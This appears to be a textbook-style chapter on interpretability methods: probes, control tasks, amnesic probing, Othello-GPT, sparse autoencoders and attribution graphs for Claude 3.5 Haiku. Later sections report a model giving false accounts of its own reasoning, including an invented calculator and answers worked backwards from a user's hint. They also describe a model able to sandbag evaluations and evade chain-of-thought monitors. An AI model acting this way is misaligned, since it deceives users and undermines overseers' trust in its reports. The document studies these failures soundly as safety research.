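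More recently, researchers have responded by broadening what counts as a unit. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a unit can be any part of a network that yields a single number for each input and can have a meaning of its own. It may be a neuron, a weighted combination of neurons, or a feature that a sparse autoencoder has extracted from a whole layer. A combination can be unique in Zednik's sense even if none of its neurons is. Researchers still have to show that the combination is sensitive and affects the output.

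Rabiza also thinks that single neurons are often too small to explain much, and recommends looking for circuits, which are groups of connected units that turn some features into others. The chapter's example from vision is a 2021 study by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI of the units that detect curves in GoogLeNet. The researchers worked out from the weights how the network combines simpler features into curves, then set out to build the same algorithm into a new network by hand. Rebuilding the algorithm is a more demanding test of an answer to a how-question than switching units off, because it requires knowing the steps as well as the states.

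The method works best when a manageable number of units is responsible for a feature. If the information is spread over an entire layer, Zednik recommends diagnostic classifiers, which detect it from the combined activity of all the units.

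## Reading a network's arithmetic with diagnostic classifiers

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) gave diagnostic classifiers, also called probes, their name in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*. They studied networks that evaluate sums with nested brackets, such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). They had built the networks, so they were creators with a how-question: by what steps does a network that reads this sum from left to right, one symbol at a time, arrive at −1?

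### Two ways to evaluate a nested sum

One strategy, which they called recursive, is to work out the innermost brackets first. A network that did this would have to store the 5 and the minus sign after it until the brackets closed. With the other strategy, which they called cumulative, the network would keep a running total of the whole expression. It would start with 5 and subtract 2. The next minus sign is inside brackets that are being subtracted, so the network would add the 3 instead, and then subtract the 7. It would have to keep track of whether it was adding or subtracting, but it would not have to store earlier results.

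| Value held after reading | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Final bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner brackets first | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| Running total | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 |

Like the two lamp networks, the two strategies always give the same answer but produce different intermediate results. After the 3, a network that solves inner brackets first should hold −1, and one that keeps a running total should hold 6.

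Hupkes and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network, which feed their previous activity back in as a form of memory. Zednik introduces the case with simple recurrent networks, but Hupkes and colleagues could not tell whether their simple networks had learned to use the brackets. Most of their gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have extra components that control how much previous activity to keep, did well even on sums longer than those in training. The researchers probed their best GRU, which had only 15 hidden units.

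The researchers first plotted the activity of each unit separately. Two units changed sharply whenever the network should have switched between adding and subtracting, but the output layer barely used one of them. Plots of single units also can't show information spread over several units.

### Training the classifier

To test the running-total hypothesis, Hupkes and colleagues proceeded as follows:

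1. They ran the trained GRU on many sums and recorded the activations of its hidden units after each symbol.
2. They worked out what the running total should be at each of these points.
3. They trained a linear model to predict that total from the activations, while leaving the GRU itself unchanged.
4. They checked the model's predictions on other sums.

They did the same for the values that the recursive strategy requires, and compared how well the two sets of values could be predicted.

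A linear model can recover the running total even when the network's representation of it is distributed across units. Suppose one unit's activation is the running total plus the number of open brackets, and another's is the running total minus that number. After the 3 in the sum above, the total is 6 and three brackets are open, so the activations are 9 and 3. Neither unit detects the total alone, since each also depends on the brackets, but a linear model that gives both units a weight of 0.5 gets the total right every time.

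### Evidence for the running total

The results favoured the running total. Over 5,000 sums with nine numbers each, the classifier's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the values of the cumulative strategy, compared with 0.52 for the recursive one. Another classifier, which predicted whether the network should be adding or subtracting, was right at least 98% of the time for sums of up to five numbers and 93% for sums of nine. This matters because a network that ignored the brackets would also have a running total (5 − 2 − 3 = 0), but would be very unlikely to get the sign right so often.

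The fit was uneven, however. It was excellent for sums whose brackets all open at the start, such as (((5 − 2) − 3) + 7), but both strategies go through the same values on these sums (here 5, 3, 0 and 7), so the result doesn't favor either one. The running-total classifier did badly on sums whose brackets all close at the end, such as (5 − (2 − (3 + 7))), where the strategies diverge after the first number. Hupkes and colleagues found this puzzling, because keeping a running total in such a sum never requires recalling an earlier sign. The GRU itself made larger errors on these sums, which may explain part of the poor fit. The case for the running total therefore depends on the sums that mix both patterns.

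The predicted values also changed gradually from symbol to symbol, whereas a true running total changes only when the network reads a number. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network's strategy "roughly approximates" the cumulative one.

They described their method as a way to investigate strategies at Marr's algorithmic level, and it does answer a how-question, since it traces a series of intermediate states. But they could compare the two strategies only because they had written both down beforehand. If the GRU had used a third strategy, both correlations might have been low, and the classifiers would not have revealed what it was. Listing the possible strategies is much harder for a network that assesses loan applications than for one that does sums.

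### When the probe does the work itself

Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear classifier because they wanted it to read the total from the GRU's activity rather than calculate it. A more powerful classifier might recover the symbols and do the sum itself.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the internal activity of a language model called ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, the probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and they defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its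 accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely better than the linear one at identifying parts of speech but far better at memorising meaningless labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which part of a model looks most informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0).

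*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. The paper points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, whereas in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the control task therefore just memorises the tags, and the task looks little like real language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who already has the model's internal activity. This accounts for the probe's effort as well as its accuracy.

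### Removing the information

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present in the network. The network may never use it, just as a unit that is active wherever there are trees may not cause any trees to appear.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a network uses information about a property by removing that information and observing what happened to the output. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the part of every internal state that the probe relied on. They then trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. In the example with activations of 9 and 3, the probe relies on their average, so the deletion subtracts 6 from both and leaves 3 and −3. This removes the running total, but half the difference between the units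 is still 3, the number of open brackets.

The researchers applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions from the internal states. The table shows the results for three of their six properties.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Guessing the most common label (%) | Word prediction before removal (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
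|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

When BERT could see the words it was predicting, a probe could detect the ends of phrases quite well, yet BERT predicted the words just as well without this information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in an earlier layer. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The information may therefore play a small part when the words are hidden.

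Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removing the property affected the output. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the result for phrase ends shows that a probe can detect information that is unimportant to the output.

Removal can delete more than the target information. To erase grammatical relations, such as which word is the subject, the researchers had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but it also fell to 12% when they deleted random directions, so this result is weak evidence about grammar. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiments, found the same overall pattern, and proposed two methods intended to remove the target information more precisely.

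### Harding's three criteria

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed criteria for deciding when a probe has found a representation rather than just a correlation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) lists them as information, use and misrepresentation. The pattern of activity must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

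Hupkes and colleagues' evidence addresses the first criterion. They did not test the second, because they did not change the running total inside the GRU to see whether the answer changed with it.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a less demanding tradition, which explains representation as carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. If carrying information were enough, a good probe could establish that a network represents something without any test of whether the network uses that information. For a how-question, though, Harding's stricter standard seems right, because an engineer who wants to change a network's behaviour needs states that affect it. Zednik likewise says that feature detectors must be causally effective.

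*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria are tied to a particular task. A pattern could then count as a representation when the network performs one task but not when it performs another, which makes claims about representation less general. The paper also argues that the third criterion is unnecessary because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

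### Correcting a language model with its own probes

Zednik thought diagnostic classifiers had a serious disadvantage compared with feature detectors. Engineers can switch a detector off, but he found it unclear how anyone could use a classifier's outputs to modify a system's behaviour systematically.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, including Hupkes and Zuidema, had already done something similar in *Under the Hood* (2018). They studied a recurrent language model that had to choose between singular and plural verbs, which is difficult when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The owner of the three old boats sails". They trained classifiers to predict from the model's activity whether the verb should be singular or plural.

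When the model went on to choose the wrong verb, the classifiers were often already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun appeared. After that noun, their accuracy fell below chance. Giulianelli and colleagues took this to mean that the information had disappeared. But a classifier that performs worse than chance is still picking up something, perhaps the number of the misleading noun. If so, these states would be good examples of misrepresentation in Harding's sense.

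The researchers then paused the model just after the subject and compared the classifiers' predictions with the correct answer. They calculated which small change to each activation would reduce the error, made those changes, and let the model read the rest of the sentence. This is gradient descent again, but applied to the network's activations instead of its weights.

The model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The test was small, with 41 ordinary sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so the gains amount to 3 and 18 sentences. The researchers also did not try equally large changes in random directions for comparison. Still, the improvement suggests that the classifiers had found information that the model uses.

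Zednik was wrong to suggest that the technique offers no way to intervene, because an engineer can use a classifier's weights to work out which activations to change. His remark is true of the classifier's *outputs*, since a prediction of "plural" does not identify those activations. But the method used in the experiment is not a repair that an engineer could simply install, because the researchers needed the correct answer for each sentence to know which way to push the activations.

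Zednik also doubted that classifiers could locate a representation more precisely than somewhere in the system. Giulianelli and colleagues trained separate classifiers for ten components of the model. On sentences the model got right, the classifiers for the second layer's main activations and memory were 90% and 91% accurate, compared with 74% and 76% for the first layer's. A programmer can use these results to decide which layer to examine, though they don't answer a where-question in Zednik's sense.

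### The board inside Othello-GPT

Stronger evidence that networks use what probes find comes from work on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on the moves of 20 million random games. It learned to add a legal move to a list of moves, though it received only the name of each square played, without the rules or any picture of the board.

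The network's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It could not have done this by memorising games, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the network tracked the state of the board, so they trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty.

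Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% on the trained network, not much better than the roughly 27% they had on an untrained one. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7% on one layer of the trained network, but it stayed above 25% on the untrained one, so training had made the board much easier to recover. The comparison does not show how much of the computation the probe itself was doing, a concern that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises.

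Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's activity until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They repeated the change in later layers, which could otherwise restore the original board from unaltered activity. The network then tended to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes such results to confirm that the board representation plays a causal role.

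*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network codes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes trained with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" could read the board, and simple linear changes to the network's activity altered the moves it predicted.

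The hallway lamp shows why the choice of labels matters. A disc is black if it is mine and I am playing black, or if it is yours and you are playing black. Working out its colour means combining two yes-or-no facts the way the lamp combines its switches. No weighted sum can do that, so the nonlinear probe had to perform this last step itself.

So a probe's failure can mislead as easily as its success. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often take low accuracy to mean that the information is absent. Li and colleagues looked for the right thing, the state of the board, but described it in a way that did not match how the network encoded it.

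*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even in a single-layer version of the network. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on several variants of the rules at once, and linear probes could still read the board for each variant, though less accurately than in networks trained on one game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the network's computation as two steps, first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. This is a good partial answer to a how-question because it describes a step in the computation as well as the state of the board.

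There is also evidence that the network makes limited use of the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) briefly retrained Othello networks on new tasks with small sets of random outputs, then examined how they generalised. A network that relied on the board should treat different move sequences alike if they lead to the same position. The retrained networks did not, even though they had made legal moves nearly 100% of the time in the original game. This gives Harding some support against the objection about generality, because whether the board counts as a representation seems to depend on the task.

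### Probes on large language models

Researchers now routinely train probes on large language models, and many still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows Hewitt and Liang in assigning random parts of speech to words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as a way to tell whether a high score reflects the model or the probe.

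A probe can take shortcuts other than memorising words, and the control has to match the shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied internal states from a model's written-out reasoning into another run and checked whether this recovered the answer. They then trained probes to predict which states would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position.

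The performance measure is how often a probe scores a successful state higher than a failed one, with 0.5 as chance. All 50 probes beat their controls, by 0.284 on average for LLaMA 3.1 8B and by 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. If the controls were at chance, as expected with shuffled labels, the probes ranked the two states correctly a little more than three-quarters of the time, which is much better than guessing but far from reliable for any single state.

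Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little without two reference points. The *floor* is how well one could predict the property from some simple part of the input, and the *ceiling* is how well one could predict it from the whole input. What matters is how much of the gap the probe covers:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several scientific studies, where the right weight for each study depends on how much the studies really differ. A probe for the total weight scored 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on data of a different kind (1 would be perfect prediction). The score fell because the new data contained less information about the total weight, not because the network's representation had deteriorated. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe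 recovered 78% of the range between them on the familiar data (0.63/0.81) and 82% on the new data (0.31/0.38).

Garg also re-examined four well-known claims, based on probes, that language models represent geography, the Othello board, truth, and the demographics of their users. Some held up when compared with a floor calculated from the text alone, but the text largely explained others. For example, if users mention their grandchildren, a probe may be able to predict their age group from the model's activity even if the model has done little more than carry the word forward.

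An examiner who wants to know whether a model has inferred something about its users should therefore ask for the probe's baseline score as well as its actual score. The examiner would also need an intervention to find out whether the model acts on the inference, because Garg's method does not test this. In every case, someone must first choose what the probe should look for. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which uses probes to study rule violations in Othello-GPT, contrasts probes in this respect with sparse autoencoders, which look for features in a network's activity without labels.

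## Features and circuits inside a language model

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a detailed attempt to trace how a commercial language model arrives at its answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic had released five months earlier. Like Hupkes and colleagues, they were creators with a how-question, but nobody can list in advance all the strategies a language model uses. They therefore used a method that first finds features, which people then name.

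### Why one neuron has several meanings

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one new token at a time. Its attention layers move information from one token's position to another. Its other main layers, called multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, consist of ordinary neurons and process the information at each position.

Neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, as some neurons in image networks do. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents each concept across multiple neurons and so can hold more concepts than it has neurons.

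Suppose two neurons represent three topics. Their activations are 1 and 0 for a text about dogs, 0 and 1 for a text about bridges, and 1 and 1 for a text about songs. The first neuron responds to dogs and songs and the second to bridges and songs, so neither has a single meaning. The three patterns still distinguish the topics, except that a text about both dogs and bridges gives the same activations as one about songs. Superposition therefore causes few errors if the concepts a network represents rarely occur together. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so a language model can represent many more of them than it has neurons.

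### How a sparse autoencoder separates the features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the activity from those features. In symbols:

z = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂z + b

Here x is the list of activations and z is a much longer list with the strength of each feature. W₁ and W₂ are weights, b and c are constants, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each column of W₂ is one feature's pattern over the neurons, and the patterns of the active features add up to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

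‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and λ sets the price of each active feature.

In the example with two neurons, the autoencoder can reconstruct activations of 1 and 1 from the dog and bridge features together or from the song feature alone. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first option and 0.1 for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder towards using the song feature. That would be wrong for a text about dogs and bridges, but such texts are rare.

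The penalty also makes the autoencoder leave out weakly active features. Suppose the dog feature has an activation of 1 and the bridge feature 0.1. Using the dog feature alone gives an error of 0.1² = 0.01 and a total loss, including the penalty, of 0.11. Adding the bridge feature would remove the error but raise the loss to 0.2. The lowest-loss description therefore omits the bridge feature, even if the network uses it.

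The example takes the three patterns as known, but a real autoencoder has to learn them from the network's activity on a large amount of text. It learns by gradient descent, which cannot use a plain count of active features because a count changes in jumps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper that sets out Anthropic's method, replaces the count with a smooth function that is 0 for an inactive feature and approaches 1 for a strongly active one. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies sparse autoencoders to a network trained on brain recordings, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features.

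The autoencoder learns its features without labels. Researchers work out what a feature means by reading the passages of text in which it is most active, and then give it a label such as "Texas".

### From features to an attribution graph

A list of active features does not show which features led to which, so it answers only part of a how-question. To connect the features, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict the outputs of the MLP layers from their inputs, again with a penalty on active features. Each feature gets its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Substituting these features for the neurons produces a more readable *replacement model*. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active per token.

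For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely outputs, plus *error nodes*, which hold whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects them, and the strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its input. The arithmetic is this simple only because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. Layer-wise relevance propagation uses similar products to draw heatmaps, but these show only the totals that reach the model's input, while an attribution graph also shows the steps in between.

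Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program removes the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which explain about a fifth less of the behaviour than the full set did. The researchers then group related features by hand.

Haiku completes one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised shortcut seems to operate alongside this two-step route.

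A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activity inside Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

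When Lindsey and colleagues intervene on the model, they hold earlier layers at the altered values, which guarantees that certain effects in those layers match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento.

*ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers have found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different company. It notes that these findings depended on people interpreting graphs by hand, and proposes grouping and describing the features automatically.

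### A diagnosis that the prompt did not mention

Another prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom to check for. Haiku answered "visual disturbances". In the graph, the features for pregnancy and, less strongly, blood pressure activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder disorder whose features had been active as an alternative diagnosis.

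A heatmap of this prompt might have highlighted the pregnancy and the blood pressure, but a doctor would have had to guess which diagnosis connected them to the answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the example as evidence that the model reached its answer in a way that resembles understanding rather than by a superficial method. It also notes that the graph only approximates the model.

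That was a textbook case, and the result for a harder one was less clear. For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, Haiku recommended asking about chest pain, which is a good way to distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had chosen this question by comparing the two diagnoses or in some other way.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

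Haiku can also add two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. For 36 + 59, the attribution graph contains two main paths. In the first, features for numbers "near 36" and "near 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to give the correct answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

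To check this, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for "ends in 6". The model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

The answer of 98 is consistent with the method taught in school, since adding 39 and 59 by carrying also gives 98. The features for "a sum near 92" provide stronger evidence against that method, because they stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed either last digit. In the school method, the tens column depends on the carry from the ones column, so disturbing the ones should disturb the tens. Suppressing the rough estimates likewise did not disturb the path for the last digit.

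Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced how Haiku produced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same two paths as before.

They suggest the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe carrying. It learned to add because training rewarded correct answers, whatever steps produced them, so nothing in this process makes its explanation match the steps it uses.

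The correct result, 95, is no evidence that the model followed the steps in its reply, because the two lamp networks also agreed on every output. The reply is clear and its arithmetic is correct, which usually makes an explanation convincing. But an answer to a how-question is true only if the states it describes are present and have the effects described, and the evidence for that has to come from inside the model.

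The false account still explains how one can add 36 and 59, so a pupil can learn to add from it and a user can check with it that 95 is correct. But an engineer who wants to predict when this model will get a sum wrong needs to know about the two paths.

The addition-table feature is also active in texts that contain no sum. In a list of citations, it helped Haiku predict the year of a journal's volume 36, apparently by adding the volume number to the year before the journal's first volume (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature plays the same role in different tasks, whereas the board representation in the Othello network seemed not to.

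### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many newer models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before answering. Anyone can read it, so if it were faithful, it would be a convenient way to answer a how-question.

Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases. When Haiku wrote that it was taking the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it had used the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation. In the third case, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

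They confirmed this by varying the suggestion. In the cosine problem, the written reasoning always reached the answer the user suggested, while in the square-root problem the model kept to the right answer. But they chose the prompts with a good idea of what they would find, and the graphs could not show why the model used the hint.

A larger test suggests that such omissions are common. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. This test does not require access to the model's internals, but it can only detect reasons the researchers planted.

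A company that monitors its models needs to know whether someone reading the chain of thought would notice misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that misbehaviour has become harder to notice this way. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

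These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do but not how often it does it. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is reassuring only to the extent that the flags did not depend on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways to examine models beyond reading the chain of thought.

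The method's future is also uncertain. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper in 2025 that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor models. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activity through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between one written word and the next. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

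### Concepts that a model is ready to report

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The technique goes beyond the chain of thought to look for internal states a model could put into words. Bownds explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) that the lens measures the causal effect of an internal activation on the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. This identifies concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to mention them. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

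Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the *global workspace* in a theory of the human brain, which holds that a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing stays automatic. The paper's example is a person reading, who can describe an image that comes to mind but not the circuits that control posture. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, wrote a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They disclose that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to their queries. Their commentary is therefore useful expert criticism but not an independent replication.

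If Gurnee and colleagues are right, another reason for Haiku's false account of addition may be that the two paths belong to the automatic processing, which the model cannot report. Researchers could test this by checking whether the lens picks up the addition-table feature. The lens would help someone who suspects that a model is leaving something out, but they would still need interventions, because a concept that the model could report did not necessarily produce its answer.

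### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they present this as a rough impression. The published examples are all successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the shortcomings more precisely. Their largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This test was fairly demanding because they had excluded prompts on which the original was very confident. For Haiku, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. A graph is therefore a good source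 of hypotheses, but its arrows need testing before anyone relies on them. The replacement model and the original reacted similarly one layer after an intervention, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

Some of the method's failures have a known cause. When asked which year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph showed only that a feature for the text after "(B)" had led to the answer "B", and not how the model had singled out 1945, because that happened in the attention layers, whose patterns the method takes as given. When the model refused a scrambled request to write malware, almost all of the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its origin. Keller and Eisenmann, reviewing such techniques, conclude that explainable AI is still far from its goal of making all language model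 behaviour understandable.

### Tests of sparse autoencoders

Researchers have also questioned the features themselves. Features are often scored automatically: one language model describes a feature, and the score measures how well that description predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores fail to separate trained networks from random ones. Some heatmaps had failed a similar test. This is probably because even a random network passes on information about which words it has received, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "dog" in a network that has learned nothing. An easily named feature is thus weak evidence that the model learned the concept. The Sacramento experiment is stronger evidence, because a random network would have had no correct answer to change.

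The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and in one large example the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. An engineer who finds a feature for Texas cannot assume that it is a natural part of the model, since another run might have divided the same activity differently.

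The result that attracted the most attention came from Google DeepMind. In March 2025, its interpretability team compared how well sparse autoencoders and simple probes could detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe trained directly on the model's activity did almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Probes that could use only a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and the team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

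It is not surprising that a probe with access to all of the activity did better, since a sparse autoencoder discards part of it. The team had labelled examples of harmful prompts, so it knew what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues grant that simpler tools such as probes can test a hypothesis, but they expect that finding one will often be harder.

Their study of rhyme supports the claim that the method produces surprises. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active before the second line began, although they had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Someone would have trained a probe for "rabbit" at a line break only if they already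 suspected this. However, the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. They also did not record their expectations in advance, so the claim of surprise rests on their own judgement.

### Mechanism or usefulness

DeepMind's team judged features by their usefulness for a task. Many philosophers of science would instead judge an explanation by whether it identifies a mechanism, meaning parts whose organised activities produce the behaviour. Rabiza applies this view to neural networks, following the new mechanists' slogan of "explaining why by explaining how". On the strictest version of this view, a heatmap or a probe explains nothing by itself, because it only relates an input or an internal state to something else. Rabiza is more moderate and accepts that heatmaps can help find candidate components, provided that interventions confirm them.

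The addition example is a strong argument for caring about mechanisms. If usefulness to the listener were the only test, the explanation about carrying would satisfy most listeners, and there would be no basis for calling it false. The mechanistic view also accounts for the difference between Haiku's two written calculations. Both read like reasoning, but only the square root calculation had produced the answer it was supposed to explain.

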